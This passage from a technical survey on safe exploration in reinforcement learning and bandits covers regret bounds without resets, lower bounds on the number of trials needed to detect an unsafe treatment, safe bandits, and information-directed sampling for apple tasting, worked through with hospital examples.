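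The bound also depends on the prediction dimension, D, which is the length of the longest sequence of observations in which the learner could never predict the next observation from the earlier ones. At each point in such a sequence, at least two hypotheses fit everything seen so far but disagree about what comes next. Suppose exactly one of ten treatments works. The learner may see nine failures before it can be sure that the tenth treatment works, so D = 9. If there are instead ten hypotheses that all predict different results for any given treatment, a single trial identifies the true one, so D = 1. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the entropy is 2.30 nats in both cases, but in the first case the learner may need nine trials to gain that information.

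D is never larger than the number of state–action combinations and can be far smaller. Kosoy's example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same local rule. A grid of 100 two-valued cells has 2¹⁰⁰ states, but D is at most 24 if three neighbouring cells determine each cell's next value and the learner has two actions.

For Thompson sampling in a deterministic contextual bandit, Kosoy shows that the expected regret in a round is at most 4√(D × information gained / ln 2), so the information ratio is at most about 23D. If a round is expected to yield little information, the most likely prediction is nearly always correct. One can then set aside a small share of the actions and hypotheses so that the remaining hypotheses predict the same outcome for each remaining action. D limits the size of this share. An action that is best under one of the remaining hypotheses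 is equally good under the others, so only the part set aside can cause regret.

With resets, this extends to MDPs by treating the whole sequence of actions in an episode as one action. Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so roughly the next 1/(1−γ) steps matter. Summing the inequality over episodes gives an average loss per step of at most

4√(D × prior entropy × (τ+1) × (1−γ) / ln 2).

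Without resets, the learner still follows one sampled hypothesis for a block of steps before sampling another, but each block starts in the state where the last one ended. Kosoy adds an explicit no-traps condition, which requires that under every hypothesis, no action in any state lowers the long-run value the learner can expect. A bad block then reduces the learner's reward by only a limited amount, which depends on how quickly the learner can recover.

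Short blocks incur the loss from bad starting states more often, while long blocks make the learner slow to use what it has learned. With blocks of b steps, the average loss from bad starting states is proportional to 1/b and the loss from slow learning to √(b(1−γ)). Balancing the two gives an average loss proportional to the cube root of 1−γ, compared with the square root when there are resets. If about 10,000 steps matter, the total loss, ignoring constants, is 464 without resets and 100 with them.

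Kosoy's follow-up, *Dimensional regret without resets*, recovers the square root up to a logarithmic factor and also covers stochastic environments. But the new bound no longer shrinks as the prior's entropy decreases, and it requires a stronger no-traps condition, under which the learner cannot lose any long-run value, even through bad luck. The original condition only ruled out losses in expectation.

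### Where the proofs require recovery

All these proofs add up the losses from successive episodes or blocks, which works only if the damage from each one has a fixed limit. Lu and Van Roy assume that a policy's outcomes have the same distribution in every episode, whatever the learner did earlier. In Hao and Lattimore's proof, the reset ensures that a wrong action affects at most τ steps, which produces the factor τ³. Kosoy's conditions limit the damage without resets. In the table, T is the number of steps that matter under discounting.

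| Result | Growth of the regret bound, without logarithms | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy | Sτ√(τKL) | A new episode after τ steps |
| Hao and Lattimore, learning the whole environment | SKτ²√(SL) | A reset to the same starting state |
| Hao and Lattimore, learning only the group | SKτ²√L | A reset to the same starting state |
| *Entropic regret I: deterministic MDPs*, with resets | √T | A reset after each episode |
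| *Entropic regret I: deterministic MDPs*, without resets | T^(2/3) | No action lowers expected long-run value |
| *Dimensional regret without resets* | √T | The long-run value is the same from every state |

Without such a condition, regret can grow linearly even when a single choice reveals everything there is to learn. Consider a two-state version of the earlier closed-trial example, in which the trial starts open and the learner chooses between two treatments in each round. One earns 0.8 and keeps the trial open, while the other earns nothing and closes the trial for good, so that every later reward is 0. Each treatment is equally likely to be the dangerous one, so there are only 0.693 nats to learn, and the first choice reveals them all. But that choice closes the trial with probability one half, so any learner's expected regret over T rounds is at least 0.4T, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds.

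If the trial reopened every ten rounds, the learner would lose at most 8 from its first choice, and 4 on average. It would then know which treatment to avoid and lose nothing more. The information ratio in the first ten-round episode would be 4²/0.693, or 23. In the trial without resets, if we count all the later losses the first choice causes, its ratio is 4,000²/0.693, or about 23 million. If we count each loss in the round when it occurs, the ratio becomes infinite once the trial has closed, because the learner loses 0.8 per round and learns nothing. Treating the whole run as one episode doesn't help, because Hao and Lattimore's bound then grows with the square of the run's length.

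A learner can act optimally in the long run even after falling into a trap. In the two-state example, all actions are equally good once the trial has closed, so the learner acts optimally from then on but still loses 8,000. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the value of Thompson sampling approaches the optimal value, on average, in a very broad class of environments, but it uses a recoverability assumption to prove that regret grows more slowly than time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires neither resets nor a no-traps condition, because the learner can ask an adviser.

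### Starting with earlier data

Records of earlier patients can provide information without new trials. For bandits, *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) shows that an expert's past results lower the entropy term in Russo and Van Roy's bound by the mutual information between those results and the best action.

*Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) extends this idea to episodic MDPs. The information term in the bound becomes the amount the learner can still learn about the learning target from new episodes after taking the records into account. The rest of the proof is similar to Hao and Lattimore's, and again uses Thompson sampling to upper-bound the ratio.

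Chen bounds regret when the learner knows the transition probabilities and d features determine the rewards. With N past observations, regret is at most of order τd times the smaller of √L and L√(C/N). The coefficient C is higher when the records give poorer coverage of the situations the algorithm will visit. For L = 10,000 new patients, a million observations lower the bound by a factor of ten if C = 1, but do not lower it at all if C = 100. This matters for safety because doctors tend to avoid treatments that look dangerous, so their records may contain little about those treatments.

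Even good records can leave an unlikely possibility unresolved. In one of Chen's experiments, the default action earns 1, and another action has a 0.66% chance of earning 2 but otherwise earns only 0.2. A third action, the probe, always earns 0.15 less than the best one but reveals which case is true. Over 500 rounds, information-directed sampling uses the probe once and loses 0.15. Thompson sampling never uses it, because it is never the best action, and loses 1.79 on average. A learner that always takes the action that looks best loses 3.31. The probe is worthwhile only because the run is long. Over 20 rounds, sticking to the default would lose about 0.13 on average, which is less than the 0.15 lost by using the probe.

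Chen also tested a neural-network version, which the theorem does not cover, on six simulated robot-movement tasks. Its total score was 15.7 points above the best competitor's, but it gained 17.2 points on a single task, and the results are averages of only three runs.

Earlier data can also mislead the learner. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) cites results in which a prior that is off by ε adds regret of order εT², which can make the guarantee worse than it would be without the data.

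Chen's rate assumes known transition probabilities, so it does not apply to a learner that is unsure which actions lead to a trap. Records can help such a learner, but they have to be extremely reliable. In the two-state example, suppose the records leave only a 5% chance that the seemingly safe treatment is the dangerous one. The entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.199 nats, and the expected regret over 10,000 rounds falls from 4,000 to 400, but regret still grows linearly, at 0.04 per round.

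## How many trials it takes to identify an unsafe action

The regret bounds in the previous two sections are upper limits on what a good learner loses. A lower limit is the minimum number of trials that even the best learner needs to tell that an action is unsafe. If an unsafe action does harm in some of its trials, this minimum implies a minimum expected number of harms.

### The minimum for a single action

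Suppose a hospital knows that a new treatment causes a serious reaction in either 1% of patients, which it considers unsafe, or 0.1%, which it considers safe. It treats patients one at a time, can stop after any of them, and then declares the treatment safe or unsafe. The probability of a wrong verdict must be at most δ in either case.

Let P be the distribution of one patient's outcome under the true hypothesis and Q the distribution under the false one. On average, each outcome provides KL(P,Q) nats of evidence for the true hypothesis. If the hospital stops after N patients, where N may depend on the results, the expected total evidence is E[N] × KL(P,Q).

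The verdict is a summary of the patients' records, and summarising data never makes two hypotheses easier to tell apart. The expected total evidence is therefore at least the KL divergence between the verdicts under the two hypotheses. The correct verdict has a probability of at least 1 − δ if P is true, and the hospital reaches that same verdict with a probability of at most δ if Q is true. The divergence between the verdicts is then at least

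(1 − 2δ) ln[(1 − δ)/δ] ≥ ln[1/(2.4δ)].

Dividing by the evidence per patient gives the standard lower bound:

E[N] ≥ ln[1/(2.4δ)] / KL(P,Q).

Theorists call this a change-of-measure argument because it compares the same learner's behaviour in two environments. *PAC Best Arm Identification Under a Deadline* (2021) adapts it to learners that have a limited number of rounds and can run several trials at once in each round. Running trials in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the minimum number of trials.

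For δ = 0.05, the numerator is 2.12. If the treatment is unsafe, each patient provides 0.0141 nats on average, so the hospital needs at least 151 patients and should expect about 1.5 reactions among them. If the treatment is safe, each patient provides 0.0067 nats on average, so the hospital needs at least 315 patients and should expect about 0.3 reactions. Using the exact expression on the left of the inequality raises these minimums to 188 and 393 patients.

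In a simple test, the hospital keeps a score, adding 2.30 for each reaction and subtracting 0.009 for each patient without one. It declares the treatment unsafe if the score reaches 3.00 and safe if it reaches −3.00, which keeps both error probabilities at or below 5%. One reaction is not enough to declare the treatment unsafe, but two are if the second comes within about the first 180 patients. If no patient has a reaction, the hospital declares the treatment safe after 332 patients.

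Greater certainty requires fairly few extra trials. Cutting the error probability from 5% to 0.5% adds 164 patients and 1.6 reactions to the minimum for an unsafe treatment. Detecting a small difference between actions requires many more. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) considers two actions whose rewards are normally distributed with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. When δ is small, about 2(σ₁ + σ₂)²/(μ₁ − μ₂)² × ln(1/δ) trials are enough to find the better action. Halving the difference between the means quadruples this number.

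### Why rare harms are no cheaper to detect

One might hope that if an unsafe action does harm only rarely, a learner can identify it at little cost. But the rarer the harm, the more trials the learner needs. When both harm rates are small, the KL divergence is close to

p ln(p/q) − p + q,

where p is the true rate and q the alternative. Making both rates k times smaller also makes this expression about k times smaller. The minimum number of trials is then about k times larger, and the expected number of harms, which is p times the number of trials, hardly changes.

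| Harm rate if unsafe / if safe | Minimum trials if unsafe | Expected harms | Minimum trials if safe | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.1% | 151 | 1.5 | 315 | 0.3 |
| 0.01% / 0.001% | 15,116 | 1.5 | 31,656 | 0.3 |
| 0.2% / 0.1% | 5,482 | 11 | 6,899 | 6.9 |
| 0.11% / 0.1% | 438,000 | 481 | 452,000 | 452 |

The expected number of harms depends mainly on the ratio between the two rates. If an unsafe treatment causes ten times as many reactions as a safe one, the hospital can recognise it after one or two reactions. If it causes only 10% more, the hospital needs to see hundreds to be sure. Rare harms are often more severe, so the same 1.5 expected harms often do more damage. A later section covers harms so severe that even one is too many.

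If a safe action never does harm, only harm can prove that an action is unsafe. To detect an unsafe action with 95% probability, the learner must accept at least a 90% chance that the action does harm during testing. The minimum is 90% rather than 95% because the error limit permits a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The learner can avoid most of this harm if a less serious effect also reveals the danger, because the KL divergence in the bound covers everything the learner observes, not only the harm. Suppose a blood test is abnormal in 50% of patients if the treatment is unsafe and in 10% if it is safe. Each test then provides 0.51 nats when the treatment is unsafe, so the minimum falls from 151 patients to about four, with 0.04 expected reactions. But the hospital has to know beforehand what an abnormal result means.

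### Bandits with a limit on risk

A learner with several actions has to look for unsafe ones while trying to earn reward. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies a bandit in which every trial yields a reward and a measure of harm, both between 0 and 1. An action is unsafe if its mean harm, or risk, exceeds a known limit α.

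The learner's loss in each round is either the reward it gives up compared with the best safe action or the amount by which the risk exceeds α, whichever is larger. A high reward therefore cannot make up for excess risk. Suppose one action earns 0.5 without any risk, and another earns 1 but always does harm. If α = 0.1 and the limit applies only to the total harm, the best policy over 10,000 rounds uses the harmful action 1,000 times. Under this measure, each of those uses adds a loss of 0.9, so a good learner has to stop using the action.

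Their basic algorithm calculates a lower confidence limit on each action's risk and an upper confidence limit on its mean reward. It excludes actions whose lower risk limit is above α and chooses the one with the highest reward limit from the rest. It therefore treats an untested action as safe until the results indicate otherwise. Methods that require evidence of safety before trying an action need a known safe action to start from, and a later section covers them.

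A second version replaces the reward limits with Thompson sampling. The third version also uses posteriors for the risks, comparing α with a low quantile of each one, which works like a lower confidence limit. The direct counterpart of Thompson sampling, rejecting an action when a single draw from its risk posterior exceeds α, fails if the risk of the best safe action is exactly α. About half of the draws for that action are then too high, however much data the learner has, so the learner keeps rejecting it and the loss grows linearly.

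Write μ and ν for an action's mean reward and risk, and μ* for the mean reward of the best safe action. KL(p,q) now stands for the divergence between yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities p and q. For the basic algorithm, the expected number of uses of any action other than the best safe one is, to leading order, at most

ln T / max[KL(μ,μ*), KL(ν,α)].

The first divergence counts only if the action earns less than the best safe action, and the second counts only if the action is unsafe. Summing these limits over the unsafe actions bounds the number of unsafe choices. Multiplying each action's limit by its loss per use and summing over all actions bounds the total loss. Both totals grow only logarithmically with T.

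Suppose the limit is a reaction rate of 0.1%, and an unsafe treatment causes reactions in 1% of patients but works better than any safe one. The formula allows 655 uses of the unsafe treatment over 10,000 rounds and 982 over a million. The 655 uses would cause an expected 6.5 reactions. The minimum for the one-off test was only 151 patients because the test could be wrong 5% of the time. Here a wrong verdict could affect thousands of later patients, so the acceptable error probability is about 1/T, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln T.

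The logarithmic formula omits terms that grow more slowly with T but can be very large when an action is only slightly worse or slightly too risky. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama also prove a bound that holds however small these differences are. It grows roughly as √(KT ln T). For K = 10 actions and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 5,240, more than half the maximum possible loss.

### Why every good learner needs some unsafe trials

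The change-of-measure argument gives a lower bound on how many times a learner must try an unsafe action. It compares the true environment with a second one that differs only in that this action is safe and slightly better than all the others. A good learner would choose the action in nearly every round of the second environment, but hardly ever in the true one. To behave so differently, it needs about ln T nats of evidence about which environment it is in. Because the other actions are the same in both environments, all of this evidence has to come from trying the unsafe one.

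The expected number of uses is therefore at least

ln T / [KL(μ,μ*) + KL(ν,α)]

for large T, if rewards and harms are independent yes-or-no outcomes. The divergences count under the same conditions as before. For an unsafe action that earns at least as much as the best safe one, only the second divergence remains and the two bounds agree. For an action that is both unsafe and less rewarding, they differ by a factor of at most two, because the algorithm does not combine the two kinds of evidence.

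The lower bound applies to algorithms that do well in every environment of this kind. Such an algorithm cannot limit its unsafe trials to a fixed number, because the number required keeps growing slowly with T. A learner that can rule out some environments in advance may avoid this growth. With the two treatments that help 80% and 20% of patients, the total expected regret stayed below 1.5 because the learner knew those were the only possible success rates.

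Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama tested their algorithms on simulated patients, using results from a trial of an arthritis drug. The 300 mg dose helped 53.7% of patients, but 29.3% had infections. With 75 mg, 46.9% improved and 18.4% had infections. With the infection limit set at 21%, 75 mg is the best safe dose, and 300 mg and 25 mg are unsafe. For 50,000 simulated patients, the leading term of the bound is about 880 unsafe choices. Nearly two thirds of these are at 300 mg, which the algorithm can rule out only by its infection rate because it helps more patients than 75 mg. All three versions of the algorithm stayed well within the bounds, and the fully Bayesian one did best.

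If the limit were 20%, the 150 mg dose, with an infection rate of 20.9%, would also be unsafe. It is almost as effective as 75 mg and only just over the limit. The paper estimates that the algorithm would need about 100,000 patients before it gave 150 mg to fewer than a third of them.

In another simulation, the risk limit was 0.5, and an unsafe action with a risk of 0.6 was just as rewarding as a safe one. The basic algorithm used the unsafe action about 550 times in 50,000 rounds. Two earlier methods that limit only average risk used it at least 8,000 times.

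### Finding the best safe action

In best-arm identification, the learner runs as many trials as it needs to identify the best action, and the rewards it earns during those trials do not count. With a safety constraint, it must identify the most rewarding action among the safe ones. This setup suits a laboratory study that ends before anyone uses the result, but it does not penalize harm during the study.

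The change-of-measure argument again gives the minimum number of trials for each action. The learner must rule out that its chosen action is unsafe, which takes at least ln[1/(2.4δ)] / KL(ν,α) trials of that action. For each other action, it must rule out that the action is both safe and better. If reward and harm are independent, this takes at least

ln[1/(2.4δ)] / [KL(μ,μ*) + KL(ν,α)]

trials, where the two divergences count under the same conditions as in the safe bandit. A safe action whose risk lies exactly at the limit can never pass, because no amount of data distinguishes it from one just above the limit.

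Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama describe several approaches to this problem. In papers from 2018 and 2019, Katz-Samuels and Scott combined optimistic and pessimistic confidence limits to find the best safe action. In 2021, Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson let the dose of each drug vary and assumed that benefit and risk both rise with the dose, so one dose that is too risky rules out all higher doses of the same drug. Related work on dose-finding looks for the dose whose risk is closest to the limit, so it treats a risk slightly above the limit the same as one equally far below it. It relies on the same assumption about benefit and risk, which makes sense for one drug but gives no way to compare different drugs.

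### Different goals need different numbers of trials

Suppose three of ten treatments cause reactions in 1% of patients and the other seven in 0.1%. The learner knows that these are the only possible rates, but not which treatment has which.

To list all the unsafe treatments with at most a 5% chance of any mistake, a learner needs at least 151 trials of each unsafe treatment and 315 of each safe one, or about 2,650 trials in total. Finding a single safe treatment takes far fewer. A learner that tests the treatments one at a time, in random order, and stops at the first one that passes will test 0.375 unsafe treatments on average before it reaches a safe one. If each test took the minimum number of trials and made no errors, the search would take about 370 trials on average.

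For a learner that wants low regret over 10,000 rounds, the number of unsafe trials depends on the treatments' rewards. If the unsafe treatments work better than all the safe ones, the leading term of the safe-bandit bound allows 655 uses of each. If the unsafe treatments have a mean reward of 0.3 and the best safe treatment has 0.8, this term allows only 16 uses of each, because the learner can reject them for their low rewards.

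| Goal | Total trials | Uses of unsafe treatments | Expected reactions from those uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify every unsafe treatment | 2,650 | 452 | 4.5 |
| Find one safe treatment | 370 | 57 | 0.6 |
| Keep regret low when the unsafe treatments work best | 10,000 | 1,965 | 20 |
| Keep regret low when the unsafe treatments work badly | 10,000 | 47 | 0.5 |

A learner that needs only one safe treatment thus causes about an eighth as many reactions to unsafe treatments as one that draws up the full list. But that treatment may be mediocre, and finding a better one takes more tests. Drawing up the full list is worth the extra reactions mainly if the best treatment may run out.

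If an unsafe treatment had a reaction rate just above the limit, at 0.11% instead of 1%, a complete list of which treatments are unsafe would require hundreds of thousands of trials. But a learner penalized in proportion to the excess risk would receive only a very small penalty for using that treatment by mistake.

### What a lack of information costs

The change-of-measure argument compares two environments at a time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, covers many at once. Suppose one of K treatments is better than the others by ε, and each is equally likely to be the best. The learner's choice in a round is then a guess at the best treatment. If the learner gains I nats about the best treatment over the whole run, Fano's inequality implies that each guess is wrong with a probability of at least 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln K. Every wrong guess costs ε, so

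Bayesian regret ≥ εT × [1 − (I + ln 2)/ln K].

To choose the best of ten treatments in 90% of rounds, a learner must gain at least 1.38 of the 2.30 nats. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general version for any set of policies whose mean rewards differ by at least ε. This bound is half as large because the learner may choose a policy in between.

Bounding the information the learner can gain gives a regret bound that does not depend on I. In T rounds the learner gains at most a constant times ε²T nats, since small differences ε between actions are hard to detect. If ε is large, the learner soon finds the best action, and if ε is tiny, mistakes add almost no regret. Regret is highest in between, when ε is around √(K/T), or 0.03 for ten treatments and 10,000 patients. The resulting lower bound on worst-case regret is of order √(KT), which is known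 to be the best possible rate.

For linear bandits, the method gives only √(dT), although the true rate is d√T. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, explain why such gaps arise. Fano's inequality comes from statistics, where the data don't depend on the statistician's choices, but a bandit learner's choices determine what it sees. An earlier theory of interactive learning accounts for the difficulty of exploring, but it essentially compares only two environments, so it misses the difficulty of estimating many unknown quantities together. In a linear bandit, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of d²/ε² trials, but that theory accounts for only d/ε². Their "interactive Fano method" covers both difficulties by comparing the learner's actual run with hypothetical data from a reference environment.

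A learner also gains information at different rates during a run. *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making* (Gu, Han and Qian, 2025) analyses a bandit in which one action is better than the rest by a fixed margin. The learner's information about which action is best grows linearly at first, then quadratically, then linearly again. The first trials may therefore be a poor guide to how fast the learner will gain information later.

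Shufaro and colleagues also give a lower bound on worst-case regret for a learner that can gather only a limited amount of information, R. The bound is of order √(KT ln K / R), so it doubles when R falls to a quarter of its value. For Thompson sampling, they prove an upper bound that is larger by a factor of √(ln K).

A learner may be able to avoid some regret by getting information from elsewhere. In one experiment, a small language model answers 200 multiple-choice questions and can send any of them to a larger model for a penalty of 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. One policy uses the small model's answer probabilities to estimate how much information the larger model would add. When this policy sent half of the questions to the larger model, its regret was 38, compared with 44.5 for sending the same number at random. Sending every question reduced regret further,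 to 22, because the penalty was too small to give much reason to be selective.

### Lower bounds that depend on the prior

Russo and Van Roy noted that they knew of no general lower bounds that depend on the prior. Without such a bound, we cannot tell how tight their upper bound is. Later results covered only particular kinds of prior, such as normal distributions.

Shufaro and colleagues offer a more general answer. For K unrelated actions, they give a lower bound of order

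√(K × H(A*) × T / ln K),

which differs from Russo and Van Roy's upper bound by a factor of √(ln K), apart from constants. They assume that similar policies are hard to tell apart, and that in every round the learner's choice probabilities differ from the prior probabilities of the best action by a minimum KL divergence proportional to H(A*). They argue that any algorithm that learns the best action meets the second condition. Strictly speaking, Thompson sampling does not, because in the first round it chooses exactly according to the prior.

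A bound of this form cannot hold for every prior. In the 80–20 example, the entropy is the maximum for two actions, and a learner that always picks the treatment that currently looks better meets the second condition in every round. Yet its expected regret stays bounded, while the formula grows with √T. The result can therefore hold only if its first assumption excludes such easy problems.

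## When only costly actions are informative

So far, an action has usually revealed its own result, so the learner gained information even from a poor choice. In many safety problems, however, the cautious choice reveals nothing, and a learner that plays safe can stay wrong indefinitely. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a hospital that withholds a new drug doesn't see whether it would have caused a reaction.

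### Apple tasting and partial monitoring

The standard example is apple tasting, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in 1992. Apples arrive one at a time at a packing plant, and a worker decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it. Only tasting shows whether the apple is bad. Tasting a good apple wastes it, but a bad apple that isn't tasted goes to a customer. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives credit card fraud as a practical case, since the company finds out immediately whether a payment is fraudulent only if it investigates.

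In one of their simulations, the losses are as follows:

| Action | Loss if the apple is good | Loss if the apple is bad | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1 | 0.1 | Whether the apple is bad |
| Let it pass | 0 | 0.7 | Nothing |

With these losses, the learner should taste an apple if the probability that it is bad exceeds 62.5%. Tasting a bad apple is the right decision, whereas a bank makes a mistake when it accepts a bad applicant. The feedback is the same in both cases, since only tasting or accepting is informative.

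Apple tasting is a simple case of partial monitoring, a framework that specifies losses and feedback separately. One table gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives the feedback the learner receives. An informative action can therefore have a higher loss than an uninformative one, and the learner may never see its own losses.

Grant and Leslie cite results that sort all such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes, according to the lowest worst-case regret any learner can achieve over T rounds. This regret stays constant in "trivial" problems and grows as √T in "easy" ones, T^(2/3) in "hard" ones and T in "hopeless" ones. Ignoring constants, the last three rates give 100, about 464 and 10,000 when T is 10,000.

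Apple tasting is easy in this sense because the informative action is sometimes the right one. If the learner is unsure whether to taste because the two actions are almost equally good, tasting adds almost no regret. In a hard problem, only a clearly inferior action can provide the information the learner needs.

### A test that Thompson sampling never runs

In the example from earlier sections, one treatment helps 80% of patients and the other helps 20%, with even odds on which is which. Suppose now that patients never report back, so the hospital learns nothing from treating them. It can instead use a patient's appointment for a test that shows with certainty which treatment is better. That patient goes untreated, which counts as a reward of 0.

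Like the probe in Chen's experiment, the test is never the best action, because either treatment earns more than the test's reward of 0, so Thompson sampling never runs it. It keeps choosing between the treatments at random and loses 0.3 per patient on average, or 3,000 over 10,000 patients, whereas a single test would have lost 0.8.

Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 0.3 per round here and gains no information, so its information ratio is infinite. The earlier upper bound of K/2 does not apply because it assumes that the learner sees the reward of the action it takes.

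Thompson sampling can also do badly when the learner sees its rewards. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes a problem in which exactly one of K actions earns 1 and the others earn nothing. An extra action earns at most 0.5, but the exact amount identifies the best action. Thompson sampling takes only actions that might be optimal, so it never takes the extra action and has to try the others one by one. With 1,000 actions, it fails about 500 times on average before it finds the right one, although taking the extra action once would have identified it while forgoing less than 1 in reward. Algorithms based on upper confidence bounds have the same weakness for the same reason.

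### How information-directed sampling chooses

Information-directed sampling picks the action probabilities that minimise the information ratio Δ²/g, so an action can be worth taking for its information alone. The MDP version described earlier applies the same rule to whole policies.

In the hospital example, the learner first works out the regret and information of each action. Either treatment has an expected regret of 0.3 and provides no information. The test has a regret of 0.8 and provides 0.693 nats, which is all there is to learn. If the learner runs the test with probability p and otherwise gives one of the treatments, the expected regret and information are

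Δ = 0.3 + 0.5p and g = 0.693p.

The learner then looks for the value of p that makes the ratio smallest:

| Probability of testing | Expected regret | Expected information (nats) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.139 | 1.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.416 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.92 |

The minimum is at p = 0.6, so the first patient has a 60% chance of undergoing the test. If the hospital runs the test, it learns which treatment is better and gives it to every later patient. Otherwise it learns nothing, and the next patient again has a 60% chance of being tested. The expected total regret is 1.0, compared with 3,000 for Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy's theorem guarantees only that the expected regret is at most √(0.87 × 0.693 × 10,000), or about 77.

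Testing the first patient for certain would have been slightly better, with a regret of 0.8. Information-directed sampling doesn't do this because it optimizes one round at a time, without accounting for how many patients remain. With only two patients, it would be better not to test, since giving both a random treatment has an average regret of 0.6.

Whenever only one action is informative, the same calculation gives a simple formula for the probability of taking it:

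p = Δ(uninformative) / [Δ(informative) − Δ(uninformative)],

or 1 if the right-hand side is larger than 1. The learner therefore takes the informative action for certain if its expected regret is at most twice that of the best uninformative action.

A rule that never randomises may never try the informative action. Russo and Van Roy consider a standard treatment known to help exactly half of patients and a new one that helps either 75% or 25%. If a rule depends only on current beliefs and never randomises, it may choose the standard treatment. That choice provides no information, so the beliefs stay the same and the rule makes the same choice every time.

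The knowledge gradient rule gets stuck in this way because it values a trial only if a single result could change the next decision. Suppose the new treatment has a 20% chance of being better than the standard one. One success would raise this chance to 43%, which is too low to change the decision, so the knowledge gradient never tries the new treatment, even though two successes in a row would be enough. The expected loss is 0.05 per patient, or 500 over 10,000 patients. Information-directed sampling avoids getting stuck, giving the new treatment to the first patient with probability one third. Thompson sampling gives it with probability one fifth, and it also avoids getting stuck because the informative action might be optimal in this problem.

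### The generalised information ratio and the T^(2/3) rate

One test was enough in the hospital example because it was perfectly accurate. If each test gives only weak evidence, the learner may need many of them, and its regret can grow much faster.

Suppose the two treatments' success rates differ by ε, and each test adds a loss of c. As with the biased coins, finding the better treatment takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, so a learner that runs n tests can reliably detect only differences larger than about 1/√n. Testing adds cn to the learner's loss, and choosing the wrong treatment afterwards adds about T/√n in the least favourable case. The total loss is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3), and it is then also of order T^(2/3).

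In an ordinary bandit, the learner can gain the same evidence by trying the worse treatment, which adds only ε to regret each time, so worst-case regret grows only as √T.

The usual information ratio reflects this difference. Suppose the better-looking treatment has an expected regret of ε, testing adds c to that regret, and each test provides about ε² nats. If the learner tests with probability p, its expected regret is ε + pc and it gains pε² nats. Information-directed sampling chooses p = ε/c, which gives a regret of 2ε, information of ε³/c and a ratio of 4c/ε. With c = 0.5, the ratio is 200 for ε = 0.01 and 2,000 for ε = 0.001. The ratio grows without bound as ε shrinks, so the √T theorem does not apply.

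The generalised information ratio replaces the square by another power, λ:

Γ_λ = Δ^λ / g.

In this example, Γ₃ is (2ε)³ / (ε³/c) = 8c, or 4, however small ε is. If Γ_λ never exceeds some number Γ̄, the expected regret in a round is at most (Γ̄g)^(1/λ). Adding up the rounds as before, with Hölder's inequality in place of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

Bayesian regret ≤ (Γ̄ × H(A*))^(1/λ) × T^(1−1/λ).

For λ = 2 this is the original theorem, and for λ = 3 it gives the T^(2/3) rate. With Γ₃ = 4 and two equally likely treatments, the bound over 10,000 patients is about 650.

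Ordinary information-directed sampling, which minimises the squared ratio, gives Γ₃ = 8c in this example. Choosing p to minimise Γ₃ directly would give 6.75c, which lowers the regret bound by only about 5%, so the learner doesn't have to know which power is right.

### Thompson sampling for apple tasting

Thompson sampling does not have the same problem in apple tasting as it had with the test, because tasting is sometimes optimal. Grant and Leslie study a version in which each apple has d visible features, such as colour and size. The probability that an apple is bad is a logistic function of a weighted sum of its features, and the learner must learn the weights.

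The Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is provably at most of order √(dT ln T). An earlier confidence-bound algorithm, CBP-SIDE, has a larger bound of order d² ln T √T, but that bound also covers the worst case. With d = 20 features, d² is 400 and √d is about 4.5.

The learner gains information only by tasting, so the information ratio can be very large when Thompson sampling is unlikely to taste. Grant and Leslie show that the ratio is at most a constant divided by the probability of tasting. The expected information gain is that probability times the information a taste would reveal. Multiplying the ratio by the expected gain cancels the probability, so the squared regret in a round is at most a constant times the information a taste would reveal, apart from a small approximation error.

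The next step of the published proof looks doubtful. It adds up the information a taste would have revealed in every round and bounds the total by the initial entropy. But entropy limits only the information the learner receives, and the learner receives none when it lets an apple pass. The rate is still plausible. *Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling* (Neu, Papini and Schwartz, 2024) cites results showing that information-directed sampling has Bayesian regret of order √(KT ln N) in contextual bandits with K actions and N possible environments. Apple tasting has two actions, and a fine grid of possible weights makes ln N about d ln T, which gives the same rate.

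Grant and Leslie also simulated five algorithms on three problems, with 50 runs of each. In the two typical problems, which had 5 and 20 features, two versions of information-directed sampling had the lowest regret. Thompson sampling also learned to choose well, but more slowly. CBP-SIDE's regret appeared to grow linearly because it tasted almost everything. The regret of a simple method that chooses at random in 10% of rounds also appeared to grow linearly. In a separate test with 2 to 40 features, Thompson sampling's regret grew roughly as √d, as the theorem predicts.

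The algorithm with the lowest regret did not catch the most bad apples. In the problem with 20 features, CBP-SIDE caught all the bad apples, but only 53% of the apples it tasted were bad. Thompson sampling caught 88% of the bad apples, and 89% of those it tasted were bad. If letting a bad apple pass is dangerous, the loss for doing so has to be much higher than 0.7, or the algorithm with the lowest regret will be the wrong one to use.

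In the remaining problem, every apple was close to the point where tasting and passing are equally good, and the ordinary version of information-directed sampling did noticeably worse than Thompson sampling. This is because the amount of information, g, cancels out of the formula for p when only one action is informative, so the learner tests just as often when a test reveals almost nothing. In the hospital example, it would run a test worth 0.0693 nats with the same 60% probability as one worth 0.693.

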